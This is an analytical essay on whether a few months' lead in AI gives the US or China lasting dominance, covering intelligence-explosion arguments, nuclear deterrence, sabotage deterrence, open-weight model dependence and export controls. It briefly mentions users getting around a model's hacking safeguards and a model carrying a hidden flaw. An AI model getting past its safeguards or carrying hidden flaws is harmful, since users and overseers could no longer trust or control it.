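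While America was the only country with nuclear weapons, it had few of them (about 50 in mid-1948), and its leaders were unwilling to start a nuclear war to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A more ruthless government with more bombs might have gained more from the monopoly. The Soviet Union got the bomb second and still became the world's other superpower. Today, a nuclear-armed country with the second-best AI could lose a conventional war and still deter an invasion, unless AI gave its enemy a way to destroy its nuclear weapons first.

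The longest lead was in precision strike, the ability to find a target far away and hit it with a guided weapon. In 1972 American laser-guided bombs brought down North Vietnam's Thanh Hoa bridge, which had survived hundreds of earlier attacks. The United States first used such weapons on a large scale against Iraq in 1991 and had few real rivals for about two decades. By 2015 Russia was firing cruise missiles at targets in Syria, and China had built a large force of accurate missiles.

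Precision weapons contributed to quick victories over Iraq's army in 1991 and 2003. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that Iraqi mistakes in 1991, such as badly prepared positions and a lack of lookouts, made American technology look better than it was. Precision weapons didn't prevent the fall of South Vietnam or stop the Taliban from retaking Afghanistan in 2021.

### Who can adopt a new weapon, and who can copy it?

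These leads lasted from 18 months to about two decades. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz attributed such differences to how much a new way of fighting costs and how much a military must change its training, promotion and organization to adopt it.

Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require relatively little reorganization, so they spread slowly, mostly to states that could pay for them. Aircraft carriers require both money and a new kind of navy, and few countries have mastered them. When a weapon is cheap but requires a lot of reorganization, a newcomer can overtake a great power, because a successful military has many officers whose careers depend on the old way of fighting.

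Drones with simple AI belong in the cheap group, and both armies in Ukraine have adapted quickly to use them. Bondar reports that volunteers and civilian engineers design many Russian drones, and the state pays for mass production once a design has worked in battle. Private drone schools update their lessons faster than the army's own schools do. Peacetime forces have more trouble adapting. The US Army sends some of its most academically able officers to study AI, but Dotterrer reports that they are then promoted less successfully than other officers because they miss jobs the Army expects them to have held.

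*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, disputes the idea that new weapons spread easily. It argues that modern weapons have become too complex to copy from stolen plans alone. Much of the necessary knowledge is held by teams that have spent years finding out why parts fail in combination. Germany could match the dreadnought within a few years because its shipyards and steelmakers already had most of the skills. China had much more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite years of cyber espionage. The F-22 entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017, at first with inferior engines.

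The F-22's 12-year lead over the J-20 was much longer than any lead in AI models, but it ended. Outside analysts now think China has more J-20s than the United States has F-22s.

Each theory fits some parts of military AI. Rivals match the models within months, which is the opposite of what Gilli and Gilli found for fighters. But CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts the AI software in its drones because Russia can copy the hardware in weeks but takes much longer to reproduce the software. A system like Maven is even harder to copy. China could build the screens and train the models, but it would also need the satellites, the data feeds and thousands of people who had practiced using them together. If the United States keeps a long military lead, it will probably be more because of that experience than because its models are a few months ahead.

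## Could self-improving AI turn a lead of months into lasting dominance?

Rivals caught up in steam, battleships and memory chips. People who make the strongest version of the claim that second place is last place argue that this history does not predict what will happen with AI, because AI could take over the work of improving AI, which those earlier technologies could not do.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages" that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". A country with such an advantage could defeat all its rivals even if they joined forces. The United States didn't have one in the 1990s, when it was by far the strongest country, because Russia could still have destroyed it with nuclear weapons.

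In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) set out a four-step argument that the first country to develop superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

1. AI learns to do most or all of the work of AI research.
2. Progress speeds up, because it no longer depends on a limited number of human researchers and each model is better at developing the next.
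3. The leader gets to this stage first, so its margin over everyone else grows.
4. The leader turns that margin into weapons, or into control over other countries' AI projects, before anyone else arrives.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid "intelligence explosion" (the usual name for the first two steps), because a few months might separate AI about as good as people from AI that was much better. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote more cautiously that a temporary lead might become a durable one.

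In a 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic made the bolder prediction that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." At the end of 2026, Chinese companies are still only months behind, though those later cycles have barely begun.

### What a few months are worth

If capability doubles every D months, a leader that is L months ahead is

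2^(L/D)

times as capable as the follower. Nobody can put all of an AI's abilities on one scale, so it helps to think of capability here as the amount of useful research a company's models can do in a day.

| Capability doubles every | Value of a 3-month lead | Value of a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
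| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

In Tullock's contest formula with m = 1, a side that is 1.4 times as strong wins 59 percent of the time, and a side that is 64 times as strong wins 98 percent. So a lead that gives only a small advantage at today's pace could be overwhelming if progress sped up enough.

But in every row, the follower reaches the leader's present level in six months, whether the leader is 1.4 or 64 times as capable. Faster progress increases the leader's advantage in capability but not the follower's delay, so the leader has to act while the ratio is high.

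Suppose that AI capability doubles every month for a year and then hits a limit, and that the leader starts this sprint six months before the follower. The leader's AI becomes 16 times as capable as the follower's after about four months, and the lead peaks at 64 times. It falls back to 16 times in month 14 and disappears by month 18. If a country needs a sixteenfold lead to dominate its rival, it has ten months to do so.

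### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about AI's growing part in research. Some saw it as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of older software tools.

Evidence from Google DeepMind has since supported both sides. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, although AI had automated some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

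On November 29, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief in question, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. He seems to have meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI can do that without making the whole process much faster, because a programmer who finishes the code in half the time still has to wait for the training run. So the two statements may be compatible. Google also has reasons to tell regulators that its progress isn't accelerating out of control and to tell investors that it is moving fast.

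Its chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, used a stricter definition in August. He said that true self-improvement, in which a model redesigns itself without human help, was still far off, according to a Chinese-language report by 鲍, *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*. He compared AI's current role to using steam engines to build the next generation of steam engines. That kind of feedback is more ordinary, and steam still took decades to transform Britain's economy. But Sekhon expects true self-improvement within a few years, and Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI told the same conference that it could come in 2027 or 2028.

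The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and examined research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's findings. Since October 2025, capabilities have advanced about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

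Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

A twofold speed-up doesn't increase the advantage from a lead very much. If capability used to double every year and now doubles every six months, a developer six months ahead has gone from 1.4 times its rival's capability to 2 times. At the top of METR's range, it would have 2.8 times. For a six-month lead to be worth 64 times, progress would have to be twelve times as fast as when capability doubled every year.

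Believers reply that the trend matters more than the present speed. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), finds that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, so a sudden jump might be hard to foresee. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a new Epoch AI test.

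The speed-up also doesn't seem to have left Chinese companies behind. If they were three months behind in October 2025 and had kept to their old pace while American progress became twice as fast, they would have been eight and a half months behind by December 2026. Dan Wang's estimate of six to nine months is consistent with that, but if Raschka's three months is more accurate, Chinese companies have sped up too, through their own use of AI or by copying.

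### Can progress keep accelerating?

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the answer depends heavily on the "generation time", the time it takes to get from one model to a better one. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last, and the first takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and so on. Even an endless series of generations would take only 24 months, so in theory capability becomes infinite in two years. In that case, a follower six months behind would be hopelessly outclassed.

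If each generation takes at least three months, at most four fit in a year, and Ord shows that capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. It can still grow faster than exponentially. If successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, the leader is 1,024 times as capable after a year as at the start. A follower three months behind is only 64 times as capable, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 16. One generation later, that factor is 32. The leader's advantage keeps growing, as the argument requires, even though the follower is never more than three months behind.

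Several things could keep the generation time from shrinking. Training a large model takes a long time, even if AI designs it quickly. Researchers also have to test which ideas work, and these experiments use the same scarce chips as training. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improvement, adds that checking each new model may require more resources and that each round may bring smaller gains.

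If a fifth of the time between generations goes on training and tests that nobody can shorten, research can become at most five times as fast, however good the AI researchers are. A doubling that now takes a year would then take at least 2.4 months. At that pace, a six-month lead would amount to a 5.7-fold advantage, compared with 64-fold if each doubling took a month.

Believers answer that AI might find ways to train equally good models with less computing, which would shorten training runs. It could also help design better chips and produce them more quickly, as Amadori and colleagues explain. Better training methods could come quickly because they need only software, but the chip improvements would be slower, since a new chip factory usually takes years to build.

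### Beating an AI that is one step behind

An AI that could easily defeat every army of 2026 might not defeat a rival with an AI almost as good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make this point central to their case against a decisive strategic advantage. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work.) They imagine AI passing through a series of capability levels. AI at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Believers in a decisive advantage tend to assume instead that at some level, AI gives its owner power over everyone else, including a rival one level behind.

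If each level is a doubling, a country with a six-month lead would have to double its capability every 12 days to be 15 levels ahead. If its capability doubled every month, the country would need a 15-month lead.

Nobody knows how many levels are enough. Even one could matter a great deal if it let AI do something entirely new, such as finding every hidden submarine. Aschenbrenner argued that AI could advance many levels in a few months of an intelligence explosion, so his argument still holds if progress is fast enough.

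A follower can also shorten its delay by distilling the leader's best model or stealing it. The leader could stop distillation by keeping the model to itself, but theft is harder to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a cybersecurity scale from 1 to 5, on which level 5 security can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 and doubt that quick fixes could raise them to 4 or 5. A thief would still need the chips to run the stolen model and the skill to improve it. AI could also help companies defend themselves, so theft may become harder when the leader most needs to prevent it.

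The leader would have to control its own AI as well, and a very fast explosion would make that harder.

### Turning better AI into power

Some believers expect every kind of technology to advance faster once AI can do research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

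If self-improving AI made progress ten times faster, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the old pace. That is a little longer than America's monopoly on the atomic bomb, which gave it surprisingly little control over the Soviet Union. The leader would also have only six months of calendar time to build anything. It might take a week to design a fighter jet that would once have taken five years, but it would still have to build hundreds of them and train people to maintain them.

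Aschenbrenner expected robots to solve this problem by building more factories and more robots. China would have a head start, since it has about five times as many industrial robots as the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If robots could double their own number every six months, the United States would need 14 months to reach the number China has today. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, think for similar reasons that a country is unlikely to turn AI advances quickly into military dominance.

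Hacking is a more plausible way to use a short lead. A leader with superhuman hackers might cripple a rival's command systems, or damage its data centers so badly that its AI project stopped. The second matters more for *lasting* dominance, because a leader six months ahead keeps its advantage only if it uses that time to stop the follower from catching up.

The leading country might be able to secure lasting dominance without an attack. Aschenbrenner suggested that once China could see it was going to lose, America should offer it a deal. China would accept limits on its AI, and in return America would share AI's peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. But Chinese leaders would have to believe both that they had lost and that America would keep its promise after they had given up the means to enforce it.

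In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The comparison is less encouraging for a leader than it sounds, because the Spanish had far more than a few months' head start. They had steel, guns, horses and ocean-going ships, but they still depended on tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox helped them greatly.

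### Could AI make nuclear weapons useless?

To gain a decisive strategic advantage over China or Russia, the United States would need a way to stop them from destroying its cities with nuclear weapons, and China would need the same against the United States.

Aschenbrenner thought the leader's advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". Better sensors could guide missile defenses, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. AI might combine faint clues from many sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, which a first strike could then destroy. It could also attack the communications needed to order a launch.

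Such an attack would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a country has 600 warheads, roughly as many as China. If a surprise attack destroys 95 percent of them, 30 are left. If missile defenses stop 90 percent of those, three get through, and each could destroy much of a city. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 30, the defenses would have to stop each warhead with 99.65 percent reliability. The attacker would also need far more interceptors than it has today, and it could never rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy.

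The defender can respond too, for example with decoys, extra warheads or better hiding places. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these schemes and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The defender's own AI could help hide its weapons, and second-best AI may be good enough for that.

Believers can reply that nobody in 2026 can judge what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This uncertainty is a fair reason not to rule out a decisive strategic advantage, but it isn't evidence that a lead of a few months would bring one.

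AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never makes nuclear weapons useless. A government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has a reason to launch them early in a crisis, even if that fear is mistaken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that faster military decisions would leave leaders less time to call each other and find out that an alarm was false.

### Would rivals let the leader finish?

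A country that expected a rival's AI project to bring complete dominance would have a strong reason to stop it first. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on this, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a country tried to build superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project, first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on its data centers. Expecting this response would deter every country from trying.

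The proposal accepts that superintelligence could bring a decisive strategic advantage but implies that a country would have trouble gaining that advantage. Sabotage that set the leader back by six months would cancel a six-month lead.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney gave their reply the title *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in deterrence but describe several weaknesses:

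- Cyberattacks may be too weak. Even in wars between countries with skilled hackers, few have done severe damage to a chosen target. AI could also find and fix the flaws that attackers rely on.
- If cyberattacks and covert sabotage fail, only missile strikes are left, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons.
- Both sides have to believe in the threat and agree roughly on what would trigger it. Nuclear tests and missiles are fairly easy to recognize, while a dangerous training run may look like any other.
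- It would only buy time. If the computing needed to train a given model falls by 70 percent a year, a project that needs an enormous data center today will need less than 1 percent as much after four years. It would then be much easier to hide.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over computer research that looked harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take a similar risk if it could see its rival's AI improving explosively.

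Sabotage might also help the leader more than its rivals. If the leader's AI is much better at hacking, the leader can protect its own data centers and attack its rivals'. The threat of sabotage is therefore most credible while the two sides are nearly level, and weakest after the intelligence explosion has begun. A rival that understood this would have to decide whether to attack before it knew whether the danger was real.

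### Is there a finishing line?

Dan Wang believes AI will be very important but doubts it will give one country a decisive strategic advantage. In his 2025 annual letter, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he argues that Chinese laboratories are close enough that they would build superintelligence soon after American ones did. Unless the advantage is decisive immediately, he sees no obvious reason why the United States would keep a monopoly, since it couldn't keep one on the atomic bomb. He also sees no clear end point to the competition and no "shiny medal for first place". He thinks America should build more power plants, revive its manufacturing and help companies and workers use AI.

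People who believe self-improving AI could bring lasting dominance think the race ends when one country can stop all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that such an endpoint would make AI a real race, unlike the competition for a larger GDP, which never ends. They also point out that if no country gains that power, losing is much less frightening, because the losers can't be dominated and may eventually catch up.

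In the Lowy Institute article, Sam Roggeveen thinks Wang's comparison with the bomb leaves out the Second World War. Who built the bomb first mattered a great deal then, because the war would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had done so. He is less sure that who came second, third or fourth mattered much in the Cold War. He thinks the importance of winning the AI race depends on whether AI becomes a weapon greater than the bomb, and on whether America and China are struggling for survival or only for advantage. When the United States used the bomb in 1945, Japan was already losing a total war and was nowhere near having a bomb of its own. China, by contrast, is at peace with the United States, has nuclear weapons and is months behind in AI.

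## What does a country get for coming second?

China is second in AI models. If second place were last place, China would get no more from AI than Britain, France, India or the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which are further behind.

### China and the countries behind it

China is well ahead of these countries in making models. Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. France and Canada have the AI companies Mistral and Cohere, but Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) write in *The AI Divide* that American and Chinese models are more capable than any model from either company, and that the gap shows no sign of narrowing.

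In compute, China looks closer to last place. It has about 10 percent of the world's total and the United States has about 70 percent, which leaves 20 percent for everyone else. Winter-Levy and Leicht put the two countries' combined share at 90 percent, which would leave 10 percent. If ten countries split the remainder equally, each would have 1 or 2 percent.

Suppose strength in a contest is proportional to compute. In Tullock's formula with m = 1, China would beat the United States 12.5 percent of the time, and a country with 1 percent of the world's compute would do so 1.4 percent of the time. At m = 2, the figures fall to 2 percent and 0.02 percent. China's odds are still far better than the other country's, but neither country would want to rely on its odds.

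In one respect, China is worse off than the countries behind it. American export controls stop it from legally buying Nvidia's best chips, which British and French companies can buy. The UAE needs American permission, which it got in November 2025 for the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced chips. Its main AI company, G42, had earlier agreed to remove Chinese hardware from its data centers. China is trying to make its own chips instead, and Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says Chinese leaders have strong incentives to build a supply chain that needs no foreign help.

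China also has more bargaining power than Britain, but in its 2025 trade dispute with the United States that power came from mines and refineries, and China would have had it even with worse AI. In October, China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks it agreed to suspend the controls for a year, and the United States lowered tariffs and suspended some of its own restrictions. Britain had no similar leverage that December, when Washington reportedly suspended a technology deal with it over British food safety standards.

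Much the same is true of military power. China, Britain, France and India all have nuclear weapons, which probably do more to protect them from invasion than their rank in AI does.

### How countries further behind share in the gains

People in a country with no leading AI company can still rent the best models. Microsoft estimated that 64 percent of working-age people in the UAE used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 44 percent in France, 39 percent in Britain and 28 percent in the United States, which makes the best models. Its estimate for China was 16 percent, but that may be too low because Microsoft sees relatively little of what people do on Chinese apps.

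Countries behind the leader can also download open-weight models. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, hospitals in Jaipur and Shanghai could download them on the same day. For that model, India is no further behind the United States than China is, although the hospital in Jaipur would still need chips to run it.

Smaller models can run on a laptop or phone. A Stanford study cited in a Foreign Affairs essay found that such local models could accurately answer 23 percent of questions in 2023 and 71 percent in 2025.

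Winter-Levy and Leicht argue that countries can't stockpile AI as they can weapons or fuel, because every request to a frontier model depends on someone else's data center. That is true of rented models, but a country can keep a copy of an open-weight model indefinitely, even though the copy will go out of date. Winter-Levy and Leicht also point out that each new generation of frontier models has so far needed more computing power to run, so a poor country may be unable to afford to run the best open-weight model even when the weights are free.

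People benefit from AI when they buy things others made with it. If AI makes imported goods 5 percent cheaper and imports are a fifth of what a country buys, its people save about 1 percent of their spending. But some local producers may lose customers to these imports, as Indian weavers lost theirs to Lancashire's mills.

### American companies that use Chinese models

Companies in the leading country use the runner-up's AI too. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation, which found that American businesses, from startups to Fortune 500 companies, increasingly use Chinese open-weight models. The models are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. The investigation also found that no American open-weight model matches them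 on price and performance.

The investigators looked most closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the details:

- Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One helps to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day.
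- DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months.
- Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything.

So a country's AI companies can have the best models and still lose customers, even at home. Kahl and Mitre list the race to shape the world's AI "ecosystem" separately from the race to innovate, and America could win the race to innovate but lose the other.

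It is less clear that this hurts America. Alibaba paid to develop Qwen and Airbnb uses it for free, so most of the immediate benefit goes to Airbnb and its customers. American AI companies lose some sales, but China earns nothing from those lost sales.

The chairmen think China will profit later, once foreign users depend on its cheap technology. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described pairing cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new Chinese licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. The chairmen compare this to Huawei, whose cheap telecom equipment spread through rural American networks despite a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it.

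The comparison is only partly convincing. A model that Airbnb runs on servers in the United States will keep working if Alibaba stops releasing new ones, and the committees accept that running it there greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. DoorDash could keep using its existing model during the six months it needed to replace it. But the chairmen are right that a model can be harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower, since anyone can modify it, rename it and put it in another product. If a model had a hidden flaw, many of its users might not know they were using that model.

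Chinese commentators see different motives. In an August article on the investigation in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, experts said the lawmakers feared losing America's technological dominance and would raise costs for American companies and consumers (Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026)).

### The dangers of being behind

Countries that are behind in AI can suffer from it even if they get few of its benefits. The openness that lets them share in those benefits also helps criminals attack them. Winter-Levy and Leicht warn that a second-rate model may be good enough for an attacker but not for a defender, who has to find and fix every serious flaw before someone uses it. The House committees cite an example from South Korea, where attackers broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October.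 According to public reports, the attackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran at least partly on a DeepSeek model.

The other danger is that a stronger country could use their dependence against them. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how this can happen. Global networks tend to develop a few hubs that are far better connected than everything else. A government with legal authority over a hub can then do two things:

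- It can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a design for a prison in which one guard could see every cell.
- It can cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based system banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States used SWIFT data to find people funding terrorists. In 2012, the United States and Europe made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks, as Lawfare recounts.

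A government that controls a hub can use that control only if it has the laws and agencies to do so. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could watch the internet, because it could make internet companies hand over information, but couldn't use it as a chokepoint, because it had no domestic institutions for making those companies cut other countries off.

Rented AI models could allow both. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from customers of its Fable model for 30 days to detect misuse. Nothing suggests that the US government has used this data to spy on other countries, but an American company holds it. Open-weight models allow neither if customers run them on their own computers.

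Liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye have argued that countries usually depend on each other and that networks have several hubs, which limits any one country's power over the rest. In AI, the Netherlands has leverage through ASML and China through rare earths, but India, Poland and most other countries have nothing comparable.

### Who has been cut off?

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain and France, could have bought as many advanced AI chips as they liked. China, Russia and other adversaries could have bought none. Most other countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland and the UAE, could have bought up to roughly 50,000 each over three years, with some exceptions. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

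Cloud services have been a chokepoint too. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services within days. India had not imposed these sanctions, but they still disrupted the refiner's operations there because it depended on a foreign supplier.

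The most serious case so far began on June 12, 2026, when Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to turn both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

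The government apparently feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that the evidence showed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

Some foreign users lost a tool for protecting essential services. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organizations in more than 15 countries, including water, power and health care providers, to look for weaknesses in their systems (Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026)). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards, but the order still applied to British users.

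China lost very little, because Anthropic doesn't offer its services there. Days after the order, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released its open-weight model GLM-5.2, and the company's shares rose by as much as 48 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026).

The damage was limited everywhere. Anthropic's older models and its American competitors' models still worked, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide less than three weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). China's GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind American models in hacking. Foreign customers had an alternative partly because China was a close second. If the best alternative had been three years behind, the same order would have given Washington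 much more power over its allies.

At a G7 meeting a few days later, officials discussed letting "trusted partners" use the best American models but reached no agreement. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said the technology should be available to all countries and that Europe needed to catch up, The National (2026) reported.

In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) thinks Europeans drew the wrong lesson. He sees the order as a hasty response to a security problem, and argues that the White House could coerce its allies without hurting America's most profitable companies. The White House also knows that customers it cuts off will look for other suppliers. In 2025 it relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips to China because it feared that Chinese companies would buy from Huawei instead.

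But Reiners also reports that the European Union's top digital official went to Washington to ask for guaranteed access to American chips and models, and did not get it. A European hospital choosing a model for the next ten years has to consider what a future American government might do, even if the present one means no harm.

### Buying independence

Winter-Levy and Leicht describe three strategies for countries in this position. They can ally closely with the United States or China, as Britain is doing with the United States. They can deal with both and play one against the other, as Malaysia does. Or they can try to build their own frontier AI, which France says it wants to do. The second strategy works only if there are two suppliers worth bargaining with, so it too depends on China staying close behind the United States in AI.

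The third strategy aims for what researchers call AI sovereignty, the extent to which a country controls its own AI. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare AI to air power. A country that buys foreign fighters or borrows another country's airfield may have a strong air force only until the other country withholds permission to use them. Clancy and Naugle propose measuring sovereignty as the share of a country's AI compute that comes from its own sources, and a similar share for frontier models.

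A high score can be misleading by itself. Suppose country A uses 100 units of compute, 20 of them its own, and country B uses only 10, all its own. B scores 100 percent and A scores 20 percent. But if both lost access to all foreign compute, A would still have twice as much as B. A would also face more disruption at first, because people there had come to rely on the other 80 units. Clancy and Naugle measure total AI power separately, which helps to avoid mistaking a high score for greater power.

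Europe is spending heavily to become more independent. According to Xinhua, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans to build seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centers, for about €30 billion. That is roughly a twentieth of the $650 billion that Brookings says four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, and less than the $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years.

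Von der Leyen thinks Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. A blueprint from the EU's envoy for industrial AI, reported by EUbusiness, would raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030. That would be a larger share than China has of AI compute today. But if the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, Europe would need 39 times as much after four years just to keep its current share.

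Owning data centers also doesn't make a country fully independent. The chips inside them come from supply chains that the United States largely controls, and foreign models running on them need updates. Data centers are also targets, as Iran showed when it attacked some with drones. Winter-Levy and Leicht warn that a country that spends too little on its own frontier AI could end up close to the frontier without reaching it or making a profit.

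They think a better source of bargaining power is something the leaders need and can't easily replace. Germany has precision engineering, Japan and South Korea have robotics and advanced manufacturing, and India has a lot of data from its professional services industry. India would lose its advantage once it sold the data, whereas chipmakers continually need ASML's machines and expertise.

### What if America came second?

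In June 2025, two experts asked in Foreign Affairs what the United States should do if China won the AI race. They wanted the country to keep trying to lead, but also to prepare for Chinese models becoming better than American ones, or at least as popular around the world.

Most of their advice is about making it easy to change models. Companies could put a layer of software between a model and the programs that use it, so that they can replace the model without rewriting those programs. The United States could promote international standards for how programs connect to models. It could also encourage tests of cost, transparency and ease of modification, since American models might still win customers on those qualities even if they no longer had the best scores on other tests.

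For risky uses, the essay suggests having a weaker American model check the answers of a stronger Chinese one. The system would warn the user or block an answer that looked wrong. This would be slower and more expensive, so the experts would reserve it for uses such as medical diagnosis, fraud detection and traffic control. It would also miss errors that the weaker model couldn't recognize.

Their boldest example is a Chinese model that diagnoses illness far more accurately than any American one. They think American hospitals should use it, even at some risk to patients' privacy, and should reduce that risk by removing or disguising personal details. America would then get much of the medical benefit of China's lead, despite being in second place. They most fear that China will pull ahead and American companies won't be able to build on its models.

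This advice is also useful to a country in first place. DoorDash might need less than six months to replace its Chinese model if it had put such a layer of software around it.

### When would second place become last?

For most civilian uses, coming second is already fairly similar to coming tenth, because Chinese companies publish their best open-weight models and American companies rent out theirs. The difference would grow if companies in both countries stopped sharing their models.

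Suppose that AI capability doubles every six months and that foreigners lose access to all new American and Chinese models tomorrow. After two years, a country that still relied on today's open-weight models would have AI one-sixteenth as capable as the newest. China would still be developing its own models, though probably a little more slowly without American ones to learn from. Its AI would be much closer in capability to America's than to India's. Winter-Levy and Leicht fear something like this, but their warning is about coming third or lower, because they count China among the two countries that will control AI.

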